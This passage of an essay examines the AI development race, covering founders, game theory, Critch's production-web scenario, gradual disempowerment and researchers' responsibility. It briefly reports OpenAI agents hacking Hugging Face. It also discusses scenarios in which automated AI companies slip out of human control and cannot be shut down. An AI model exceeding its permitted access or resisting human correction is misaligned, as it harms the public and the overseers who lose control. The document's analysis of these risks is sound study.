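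Some of these people greatly affected the timing of the race. In 2022 Google and Anthropic had unreleased chatbots, and OpenAI's decision to release one changed what the others did. Different people at OpenAI might have waited, perhaps for a year or more, but they probably would not have prevented a race, because Google, Facebook and Apple were already bidding for the same researchers in 2016.

None of the founders kept the race as a whole on course, either. Musk spent years trying to hold back OpenAI, which he had helped to create, first by refusing it money and then by suing it. The US government does intervene when the race drifts from the result it wants, by removing rules at home and restricting chip exports, but it acts only for the American side.

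The emails partly support the same conclusion. The writers planned to win, but none of them wrote about planning a race. However, the two sides in a lawsuit chose which messages to release, many passages are blacked out, and the founders often arranged to talk by phone, so the emails are better evidence of what the founders wanted than of what they didn't want.

### Four people and a telephone

A few people might be able to end the race even if nobody directs it. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what makes that so hard. She grants that an ordinary person would face obstacles. But Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI could be catastrophic, and they are among the richest and most capable people alive. Hassabis has also been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

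Grace questions whether a pause would fail to happen if those four talked and decided that they wanted one. She asks whether they would be unable to win over the other people they needed or to work out inspections. She accepts that they would need the leader of China, but asks whether the obstacle is that none of them has his phone number, that he won't listen, or that they have nothing he wants. She suspects that they are not "bringing their A game".

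She asks people who call AI development an arms race to name the step at which an attempt to halt it would fail, though her argument doesn't prove that a halt is easy. The demand is fair, because the founders of OpenAI decided, before making any serious attempt, that nobody could stop AI. People have since offered several answers, some better than others.

### Power that others can take back

One answer is that the four have less power than they seem to. The writer Samo Burja distinguishes borrowed power, which a person loses on leaving a job, from owned power, which the person keeps. *Borrowed Power Vanishes When the Institution Does* gives the example of a chief executive whose employees would not follow her to a new company. On this view, a leader who stopped building AI would lose the position that gave him the power to do so.

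This applies most to Hassabis, who runs a division of a company in which Page and Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, hold most of the votes. He supported slowing down in September 2026, but Outlook India reported that Google's leaders were still emphasising acceleration. Musk controls his company, though he needs investors' money to keep it growing. Amodei has some protection, because a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of Anthropic's board. Altman's staff and Microsoft saved his job in 2023, but they might not do so again if he wanted to stop.

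AI company leaders' dependence on investors explains why one leader cannot stop alone much better than it explains why four cannot stop together. Investors who dislike a pause at Anthropic can move their money to OpenAI. If both companies pause, along with Google and Musk's company, investors have no equally good alternative, and replacing one chief executive would achieve little. They could still replace all four, but they would have to do so despite public warnings from the people who know the technology best.

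### Enemies who have already made a deal

The four also distrust each other, with some reason. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* traces this back to OpenAI's first years. Musk once called DeepMind a source of "extreme mental stress". He and Altman once agreed to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2022, when investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion, Musk told Altman it was "a bait and switch". If Musk thinks Altman broke their first agreement, he is unlikely to rely on Altman's word for another.

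Rivals who distrust each other can still make agreements that they can check. The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles for decades while they remained rivals. Distrust explains why the leaders would need inspections and not just a phone call, but not why they would fail to seek inspections.

### A gamble on winning

Each leader might prefer a chance of winning everything to a guaranteed share. Suppose two labs can stop racing and split the prize, or race with an even chance of winning. As in the earlier two-lab example, winning is worth 100, losing 0 and a disaster −100. With a 2% risk of disaster, racing is worth 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 100 = 47. A leader who values half the prize at 50 will share it, but one who badly wants to be first, and so values half the prize at only 40, will race.

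The second leader should change his mind once the risk of disaster passes about 7%. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold drops to about 1%. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so their desire to win would have to be very strong to explain their behaviour by itself.

Overconfidence would explain it more easily. A leader who thinks he has a 70% chance of winning will value racing at 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 100 = 53, even with a 10% risk of disaster. He will then race although he values half the prize at a full 50. His rival may make the same calculation, but they cannot both have a 70% chance. People who found companies against long odds are probably more prone to this mistake than most.

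### Whether they believe it

The most cynical answer is that the leaders don't believe their own warnings. Founders often exaggerate, and an investor who hears that a product could end the world may conclude only that it is powerful. Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says, but doesn't think Altman or Musk do.

The private messages are evidence against the cynical view, at least for the early years. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should not risk destroying the world in a close race. He wasn't writing for the public, but he did want money from Musk, who was well known for fearing AI, so even these messages are not perfect evidence of what he believed.

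Leaders may also believe in the danger but hold other beliefs that let them keep building AI. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* discusses a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The post calls the leaders' insistence that coordination could never happen "an awfully convenient belief". Convenient beliefs can be true, but people tend to check them less carefully. A leader's belief that their own lab is the safest is also convenient.

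Finally, some of the four do not want a halt, though Grace assumes they do. Amodei opposes one, partly because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build AI first and partly because of the good that AI could do, so he has no reason to negotiate one. This is the strongest reply to Grace's question about a full pause, but it doesn't answer the same question about a slowdown, which all four say they favour.

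### What would happen if they stopped

If either OpenAI or Anthropic stopped alone, frontier AI would advance at much the same speed, and its staff and customers would drift to the other company. Google or SpaceXAI would make even less difference by stopping its own development, though Google could also slow Anthropic by withdrawing the money and chips it supplies.

A joint stop would do more, by an amount that depends on how far behind the nearest remaining developer is and how fast it moves without the leaders. If it is L months behind and keeps a fraction s of its present speed, the frontier will advance over two years by 24s − L months of progress at today's pace, instead of 24.

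| Gap to the nearest developer still working | Keeps its full speed | Keeps three quarters | Keeps half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21 | 15 | 9 |
| 6 months | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 9 months | 15 | 9 | 3 |

If Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk all stopped, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developers would remain. Nobody knows reliably how far behind the leaders Meta and Microsoft are, but David Sacks estimated that China was six to nine months behind. By that estimate, if the remaining developers kept their full speed, a stop by the four would delay AI development by well under a year. The delay would be much longer if those developers depend on the leaders' published methods, on copying the answers of the leaders' models, or on investors who are afraid of being left behind.

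That dependence matters more than the size of the lead. Halving the followers' speed removes one of the two years of progress, while three extra months of lead remove only three months. Followers could also speed up if researchers from the stopped labs joined them, so an agreement among the four would need to cover what happens to their staff and models as well as their training runs.

Meta might not hold out for long. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement calling for ways to slow down, though he does not run the company (Fortune, 2026). Grace's four would also be much more likely to persuade Washington if they had already stopped than if they were still telling it they had no choice.

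The United States could do more alone than any other government, because it has authority over all the leading companies or could get it from Congress. If it halted development, China's developers would still be free to catch up. A Chinese halt would barely slow frontier development, but it would remove the Americans' main reason for refusing to stop. Together, the two governments could stop nearly all frontier development.

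TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced AI chips for Nvidia, Google and AMD, may have more power than any other company to slow the race, though it isn't competing in it. If it stopped making them, existing data centres would keep running, but American developers could not build many more like them for years. China would suffer less because it makes some chips of its own. TSMC is unlikely to stop, since it would lose its best customers and its government would object.

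### The man who could not stop what he started

Musk helped cause the race as one of the people who founded a rival lab out of worry about Google, but he has never directed it and cannot stop it. TSMC has had no part in anyone's decision to race, but it could slow most of the racers. Trump came to the race after others had started it, and he could halt the American side. A person who can do almost nothing alone can still be necessary to an agreement, as each of Grace's four would be to one among themselves.

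The AI race no longer depends on the founders whose early choices began it, though people who want to end it often look for whoever started it. In May 2026 a jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. A win for Musk would have weakened OpenAI, but Anthropic, Google and his own company would have kept racing.

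## Whether the race itself is an agent, and who is to blame if it is not

The AI race would continue if Musk, or almost any other participant, left tomorrow. A process that outlasts its participants can seem to have a will of its own. Companies also outlast their staff, and most people find it normal to say that Google wants something. If a company can want things, perhaps a race among companies can too.

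### A board that contradicts itself

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit say that a group counts as an agent when it represents how the world is, has goals, and acts in ways that would serve those goals if its picture of the world were right. It need not be conscious. One of their examples of a simple agent is a small robot that moves around a table and stands up any cylinder it finds on its side.

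An agent must also be fairly consistent, because one that holds contradictory views will keep undoing its own work. Consistency is harder for a group than for a person. Suppose an AI company has three directors, who agree that it should slow down if and only if the risk is serious and its rivals would slow down too.

| | The risk is serious | Rivals would match us | So we should slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
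| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board is inconsistent even though each director is consistent. It could tell a regulator that the risk is serious, tell investors that rivals would match a slowdown, and then vote to carry on at full speed. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. They proved that no voting rule is guaranteed to avoid it if the rule settles every question separately and in the same way, gives each member an equal say, and works for any consistent opinions the members hold.

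A group that wants to be consistent must therefore sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. If the board voted only on the two reasons and accepted whatever followed from them, the company would slow down even though two of its three directors disagree. If slowing down required three conditions and each director doubted a different one, every condition would pass by two votes to one, and the company would slow down against the wishes of all three.

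This is why List and Pettit think that a company can be an agent in its own right. Adding up the directors' opinions doesn't reveal what the company has decided. The company also has ways to notice when its positions clash, and employees who act on those positions whether or not they agree with them. A company can lose the ability to act as a single agent. For five days in November 2023, OpenAI's board, staff and largest investor acted on incompatible plans, and it was hard to say what OpenAI wanted.

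### Why the competitors are not one agent

List and Pettit allow that people could in principle make up a group agent without knowing it. So the fact that nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic thinks of their work as serving the race doesn't rule out that the race is an agent.

The race has something a little like beliefs, because the prices of chips and shares combine what thousands of people think about AI, and money moves in response. But it has no means of reconciling the competitors' positions. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling chips to China, Nvidia wants looser ones, and both go on lobbying. Inside one company, somebody would have to settle such a disagreement before the company could act.

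It is also hard to find a goal that the race pursues. If the race were an agent with the most obvious goal, building the most capable AI as soon as possible, it would send the best chips to whoever could use them best, in any country, and make the companies share their research. Instead, the competitors hide their results from each other, several of them spend huge sums training similar models, and the United States limits China's access to chips to slow it down. Companies and states that each want to be ahead have reason to do all of this, but very little of it would help a single agent that wanted progress. So on List and Pettit's account, the race is not an agent, although the AI companies in it are.

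### A process that can replace its parts

The race might still resemble an agent in one important way, by reaching much the same result when something disturbs it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described processes of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). They are robust because they recover from interference, and agent-agnostic because it matters little who carries out which step.

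Critch's everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and he hurries to catch up. Whoever is in front chooses the way, but the person in front may change. Someone who wants to keep one walker from eating there can find it easier to dissuade the whole group than that walker alone. The example is a little misleading because the walkers all intend to reach the restaurant, whereas nobody intends the ending of Critch's main story, the "production web".

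Software companies begin selling AI assistants that can manage a business. Managers hand over more of their work, and companies that refuse fall behind. Before long, mostly automated companies in construction, property, materials and power are trading with each other and need nothing from companies that people run. They retire their human staff on generous terms. They stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so auditors have little to examine. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it almost impossible to prove in court that the companies have harmed anyone. Even the directors cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on these companies too much to shut them down, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen.

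Critch then changes who does what in two more versions of the story, which also end in human extinction. In the second version, AI replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the third, some banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow richer, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.

One could attribute that ending to many companies that each played a part, or to competitive pressure. Critch thinks both explanations are correct, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. But someone who focuses on the companies will try to give each of them better goals, while someone who focuses on the pressure will try to reduce it. He compares competitive pressure to a control loop, like the one a thermostat uses to keep a room warm, and warns against treating the pressure as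 an agent.

Critch wrote all three stories, so their shared ending doesn't show that the ending is likely. Evidence that a process is robust has to come from real disturbances. One occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its development after its agents hacked Hugging Face. By 28 August it was training a model much more powerful than its best public one, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The race recovered within weeks, as Critch would expect. But OpenAI itself resumed the work, so the episode is little evidence of whether others would have taken its place.

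### If every machine obeyed its owner

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, objected in the comments on Critch's post that the story depends on AI systems that don't do what their owners want. If they did, he argued, an automated company would still compete fiercely and reinvest most of its profits, but only because its shareholders wanted to spend the money eventually. If air and food were running short, the shareholders' AI would work as hard to secure them as to build factories. Christiano asked why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading.

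He also thought that a competitor would lose very little by looking after human values. If competition caused harm, he expected the harm to come mostly from war or insecure property, in which case discussing treaties would be more useful. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, added that AI systems loyal to their owners could themselves work out how to cooperate.

Critch replied that loyalty comes in degrees, and that even slightly imperfect loyalty can fail over time. If an AI preserves 99.99% of what its owners want in each of a million steps, and the errors compound, practically nothing remains. Its owners may also choose to accept less loyalty. In his version, the AI chief executive consults the board often at first. This makes the company slower than its rivals, so the directors tell the AI to go ahead without asking. It obeys, and makes more and more decisions that they would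 rather it hadn't. Every board wishes the others would stop giving their AIs this freedom, but the boards never reach an agreement. Critch accepted Christiano's description of this as a failure to bargain, and said he should have made that clearer.

The point about compounding errors is weaker than it looks, because the directors would correct many of the errors if they still met the chief executive. So Critch's case depends mostly on how much those meetings slow a company's growth. The careful companies in the earlier example, which grew by 5% a year instead of 10%, took about 47 years to fall from half of the industry to a tenth. If consulting people cut a company's growth from 10% to 9.9%, the same decline would take about 2,400 years, and Christiano would be right that there is plenty of time to deal with it. But Critch's automated companies make deals much faster than people can follow,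 so waiting even a day for a human answer might slow their growth by far more than 0.1 percentage points.

Christiano also remarked that Critch's argument seems to apply just as well to people trading with each other. The AI race is some evidence that it does. Its leaders are people who know what they want, and several say they want to go slower, yet by November 2026 they had no binding agreement to do so.

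### Technology that wants things

Other writers have been less careful than Critch about attributing purposes to a process. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that "technique", meaning every method people adopt because it is the most efficient, had become autonomous. He thought that once one method can be measured to work better than another, nobody really chooses between them. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, wrote in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that technology as a whole has leanings, much as a plant "wants" light. Some of his evidence comes from inventions that several people made at once. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, so the world would have had telephones without either of them.

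The British philosopher Nick Land went much further in essays from the 1990s, describing capitalism as an artificial intelligence that assembles itself from humanity's resources, as if the future were acting on the past to bring itself about.

Ellul's argument works only if everyone agrees on what to measure. A company that judges its methods by revenue will choose differently from one that judges them by accidents. Kelly's evidence is good for whole classes of invention, but he accepted that an invention's particular form and the rules for using it are not fixed. This is close to Dafoe's view that technology looks inevitable only from a distance. Land's picture can't be tested, because one could describe either a company's pause or its next launch as part of the plan.

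The American philosopher Daniel Dennett found a way to talk like this without believing in a planner. A person playing against a chess program can predict its moves by asking what a player who wanted to win would do, without reading its code. Dennett called this taking the "intentional stance". We can take it towards anything, even a lectern, by saying that it stays where it is because it wants to, but that doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do. The stance is useful only where it predicts something we couldn't have predicted as easily without it. Dennett also thought that when it predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and in detail, there is no further fact about whether the thing "really" has beliefs and goals.

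The intentional stance is a rough guide to the race, but it works much better for the companies. Someone who imagines that the race wants more capable AI as soon as possible will correctly predict bigger data centres and shorter tests. They will not predict that Anthropic would hold back its model Mythos for four months and turn away Chinese-controlled customers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. Someone who asks what Anthropic wants and fears has a better chance of predicting all of these.

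Alexander's name for the force behind such traps, Moloch, is useful in the same rough way. It reminds people to ask, before they blame someone, whether the next person in the job would have done the same. It may also help rivals see each other as caught in the same trap, which is a better start to a negotiation than calling each other villains.

Describing the race as a demon, Moloch, makes it easy to forget that Nvidia profits from it, that only about six companies lead it, and that governments write the rules they compete under. Karpf insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. In his view, technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and regulation can change which direction is profitable.

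Personifying the race can also discourage people from acting. The open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who told *Time* about an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among his colleagues. He said they accept that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. This resignation could become what Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough people believe that nobody can affect the race, nobody will try, and the belief will seem correct.

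### When the process needs fewer people

AI could also make the race less dependent on people. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), explains how this might happen without any AI plotting against anyone. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and rulers need taxpayers and soldiers, who may refuse to pay or to shoot. Governments funded by oil often care less about what their citizens want, because they don't depend on them for taxes. If AI did most of the work, many other governments could be in a similar position.

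Kulveit and colleagues also argue that when people lose influence in one place, they lose it elsewhere too. A company that replaces workers can spend what it saves on lobbying for laws that favour automated companies, and those laws then help it replace more workers.

Researchers are the people whose labour matters most in the AI race. OpenAI's staff forced out its board in 2023 by threatening to leave, and a few hundred people who refused to work on a model could probably delay it. They will lose this power if AI can do their jobs. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. If that figure came close to 100%, the company would hardly slow down even if every worried researcher walked out.

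People have other kinds of influence. Pensioners do no paid work, but politicians court them because they own property and vote. Legal rights could protect everyone in the same way, as long as courts and officials, or the AI systems that replace them, follow the law. Christiano's objection also applies here, because an AI loyal to an ordinary citizen could warn her that she was losing influence and help her resist. AI researchers are in a weaker position than pensioners, though. A few hold large blocks of shares, but most can affect their company's decisions only by offering or withdrawing their work.

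### Strangers on a train

It makes no sense to blame a race that is not an agent, but it can make sense to blame the companies in it. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company that ran the ferry, but a manslaughter case against the company collapsed because prosecutors couldn't show that any one senior person was guilty. List and Pettit use this case to argue that a company should answer for its own choices if it can understand what is at stake and control what it does. Otherwise, people would have a reason to organise their companies so that no individual is ever to blame.

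AI companies seem to meet those conditions. They publish assessments of the dangers of their own models, and they can decide not to release a model.

Several companies are harder to blame jointly when they have no way to make a joint decision. The American philosopher Virginia Held considered this problem in her 1970 paper *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* In one of her examples, strangers are on an underground train when one passenger starts to strangle another. The rest could easily overpower the attacker together, but nobody moves. Held argued that the bystanders are responsible as a group, because any reasonable person could see what they had to do.

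In another example, three passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building. Any of several plans would save him, but they can't agree on one, and he dies. Held thought it would be unfair to blame the three for not carrying out a particular plan, since it wasn't obvious which was best. But they may be to blame for not organising themselves so that they could choose one.

The AI companies are much more like the passers-by than the passengers. They disagree about inspections, speed limits and treaties, and it isn't obvious which would work. On Held's view, the companies may still be jointly to blame for not creating a way to decide. They have had years to create one, and their leaders know each other.

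The companies have a partial excuse. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, points out that companies could be breaking American competition law if they agreed to hold back. This helps excuse them for not agreeing on limits, but it is a poor excuse for not asking the government, loudly and together, for permission to agree.

### "It's happening anyway"

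On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people had seen his posts by the next day, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

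Jacob Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, too short to keep any of his shares. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but worried that it would have to cut corners later, as the pressure grew. In his posts, translated into Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he challenged other researchers by asking whether they should keep their heads down because it is all happening anyway.

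That excuse combines two claims, that my contribution is too small to matter and that someone else would make it if I didn't. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each steals a different villager's bowl. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes just one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed nobody. But the villagers have again lost all 10,000 beans. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice should count as a fraction of the noticeable harm it contributes to.

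The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave a more disturbing version of the same problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each presses a button a thousand times to hurt that victim. No single press makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the pain is terrible. Then they change their method, and each torturer presses once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly, because their acts together cause great harm.

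Suppose a lab employs 1,000 equally useful researchers. If one leaves and nobody replaces her, a year of progress takes about nine hours longer. If the lab replaces her with someone 90% as good, it takes about 53 minutes longer. For eight billion people, 53 more minutes add up to about 800,000 years of life, so if there is a 10% chance that the lab's work will kill everyone, that delay is worth about 80,000 expected years of life. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could do the same calculation for the patients who would die during those minutes, and conclude that she should stay. The effect isn't zero in either case, and Parfit considered it a mistake in moral mathematics to call such effects negligible.

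The calculation assumes that her lab sets the pace. If a rival is level with it, slowing the lab may not delay anything. Parfit also describes a case like this, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody did wrong. In Parfit's view, the people who together harmed him are the smallest group such that he would not have been harmed if they had all acted differently.

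By this test, who is to blame for an AI catastrophe depends on when it happens. If it happened next month, the group to blame might be just OpenAI and Anthropic, if no one else has a model that could cause it. If it happened in 2030, the group would probably have to include their competitors, since one of them could have built a similar model by then, and perhaps the governments that could have stopped all of these companies.

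### What leaving achieved

Coxon's posts seem to have had a large effect, though his departure itself probably made no measurable difference to Anthropic's pretraining. Within days, the leaders of rival labs agreed that it was time to slow down, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed much of what Coxon had written. Marks added that the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

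Coxon's resignation was only one cause of all this. More than a thousand employees had already signed the July letter, and the Hugging Face hack had alarmed people who had ignored earlier warnings. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and attracted much less attention. Like the person with threshold 1 in Granovetter's square, Coxon mattered so much because other people were nearly ready to act. The response surprised him, so he can't have been relying on it, and the next researcher who resigns shouldn't rely on a similar one.

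Coxon made the decision alone, then asked people in AI safety for advice, and they spread his posts widely. Some supporters of faster AI development saw this as evidence of a coordinated plot to bring in rules that favour the biggest companies. But the help came after he had decided, so it doesn't show that the people who helped him planned the decision.

Hubinger and Marks also reached a large audience, without resigning. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff who object have influence because the companies fear being seen as the bad guys and failing to hire the people they need. That fear gives staff influence only if some of those who object are willing to leave.

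### The more careful chemist

A person who stays can say that if she left, someone worse would take her place. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, can't find work. A colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George hates such weapons, but the colleague points out that the job will otherwise go to a man who would pursue the research much more enthusiastically. If only consequences count, George should obviously take it. Williams thought this left out the important point that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, and not just for what happens in the world.

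Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join the outside evaluator METR, says many safety researchers are in George's position. They believe they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on, but that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop.

Anthropic defends its own existence in a similar way. Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports that Amodei agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" but thinks that going too slowly would put the wrong people in charge of the technology. In an October reply to Calvin, he stood by the "race to the top", in which Anthropic sets an example as a leading developer. He also listed safety measures that Anthropic had taken at real cost to its business, including supporting California's AI safety law SB 53, adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons and delaying Mythos.

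Calvin's list suggests the opposite. It includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that drops the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it can't be confident of safety. Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business and defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that the company could have handled some other matters better.

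Anthropic's sacrifices are good evidence that it is sincere, but not that its presence makes the industry safer. That depends on how much more careful it has made its rivals and how much it has sped them up. The second effect is easier to overlook, because companies don't announce that they skipped a test because of Anthropic. thezvi notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place, or from a tie for first. If so, Amodei's argument may justify staying close to the front, but not going as fast as possible to stay ahead.

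There is also some tension in how Amodei describes his own freedom. In November he wrote that how dangerous AI turns out to be is largely up to its builders and the societies that govern it. That is an admirable thing for the head of an AI company to say, but it makes competitive pressure a weaker excuse. In his September speech to the UN Security Council, Bengio complained that the industry admits its products could be catastrophic but describes itself as locked in a race. Altman told the same meeting that the world has a choice, but Bengio thinks the chief executives don't act as if they believe it.

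### Who should do something now

In his October letter, Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He acknowledged that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it conflicts with their main aim of releasing the next model. Researchers who leave could go to LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

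The advice suits some researchers better than others. Someone who does pretraining, as Coxon did, makes models more capable, and a replacement would probably do the same work in the same way. Leaving does little harm, and it might slow the company slightly. A safety researcher's replacement might care less about safety or be worse at the job, so leaving could do harm. If every worried employee took Bengio's advice, the companies would keep only those who aren't worried. The case for a safety researcher leaving is stronger if her work mainly reassures customers and so speeds up the next release, or if she can do equally useful work elsewhere, as Benton hopes to do at METR.

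Both choices assume that the problem lies with individuals. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, disagreed when he quit around the start of October. In an essay quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026), he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he thought the company was moving too quickly from one launch to the next to be careful enough.

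The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about harms of this kind in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She imagined Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Every letting agent and landlord Sandy deals with obeys the law, and some are kind to her, yet she may end up homeless. Young thought it was pointless to look for a culprit, and that everyone whose actions contribute to the housing market shares a responsibility to change it, which they can do only by acting together. Each person's share, in her view, depends on their power over the process, how much they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and how easily they can organise.

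By these standards, employees of the leading AI companies have a large share of the responsibility. CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* points out that many Anthropic employees became millionaires when the company went public, and the July letter showed that employees can organise across companies. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe has a very small share. Young's approach also gives employees more options than resigning or keeping quiet. If twenty researchers together refuse to work on a model until outside evaluators have seen it, they may achieve more than if they resigned separately, and they are harder to replace.

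In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that this lets people off too lightly. She argued that we should be able to blame people who have a responsibility to change things and do nothing about it for years. Bengio told CBS News that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier, and that he had concentrated on the good his work could do. Someone who wrote in 2026 that AI might kill everyone, and then left it to others to prevent that, would be harder to excuse than a researcher who overlooked those risks in 2015, when many others did too.

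## How competitors escape a race, and what happened when AI companies tried

Twenty researchers who agree to refuse work on a model must each trust the other nineteen not to give in. Companies and countries that want to slow a race have the same problem on a larger scale. The problem has several known solutions, but each depends on conditions that are often missing.

### Fines, threats and conditional promises

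The simplest remedy is an outside enforcer. In the earlier example of two labs in a prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 30 for racing made slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. The enforcer needs power over every competitor, a way to detect racing, and the will to punish it. The US government has or could get such power over OpenAI and Anthropic, but nobody has it over both the US and Chinese governments.

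Competitors who meet repeatedly can cooperate without an enforcer, because each can punish the other next time. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other. The winner, one of the simplest programs, cooperated in the first round and then copied the other program's previous move.

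Suppose that after each race the two labs expect another like it with probability δ, whatever they do. They agree that each will slow down until the other races, and then always race. Slowing down every time is worth 42.5 / (1 − δ) to each lab. A lab that breaks the agreement gets 60 once and 5 in each later race, or 60 + 5δ / (1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is better if δ is above about 0.32. So labs could restrain each other if they expect to compete for many years, but not if they expect this race to settle everything.

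Retaliation also works badly in a group. If one of six labs cheats, the other five can punish it only by racing, which endangers every lab, including those that kept their word.

A competitor can also promise to slow down on the condition that enough others promise the same. Since 2007 several American states have passed a law that would give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. It takes effect only once the states that have passed it hold 270 of the 538 votes, so a state that signs early risks nothing. In a stag hunt, a conditional pledge could be nearly enough to escape the race, because it removes the danger of slowing down alone and nobody gains by breaking it once it is in force. In a prisoner's dilemma, competitors would sign the pledge, but each would have a reason to cheat once it took effect.

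All these remedies depend on finding out who is racing while there is still time to respond. As in the Fudenberg and Koh model, the threat of retaliation weakens the longer a firm can race in secret.

### Fishermen who drew lots

In the early 1970s about a hundred fishermen in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, were fighting over the best places to set their nets. After years of trial and error, they agreed on a list of fishing spots, and each September they drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot east every day until January, then one spot west every day after that, so everyone had a turn at the best places. Cheating was hard because the man whose turn it was at a good spot would be there at dawn and notice an intruder.

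Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described Alanya in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She compared communities that had looked after a shared resource for a long time with others that had ruined theirs, and found eight principles that the successful communities mostly followed. The right-hand column applies each principle to AI.

| Ostrom's principle | What it could mean for AI companies |
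|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list of the developers and training runs that the limits cover |
| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Limits that don't burden only the leaders or only the followers |
| Members help to change the rules | A say for companies behind the frontier |
| Monitors who answer to the members | Evaluators with access to training runs |
| Penalties that start small and grow | A short delay for a first breach, instead of a return to all-out racing |
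| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A panel that decides whether a model has passed a limit |
| A government that lets members organise | Permission under competition law |
| Layers of organisation for large systems | Company rules inside national rules inside a treaty |

Small first penalties matter because people break rules by mistake. They also matter because a threat to race for ever makes no allowance for honest disagreements, which Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out.

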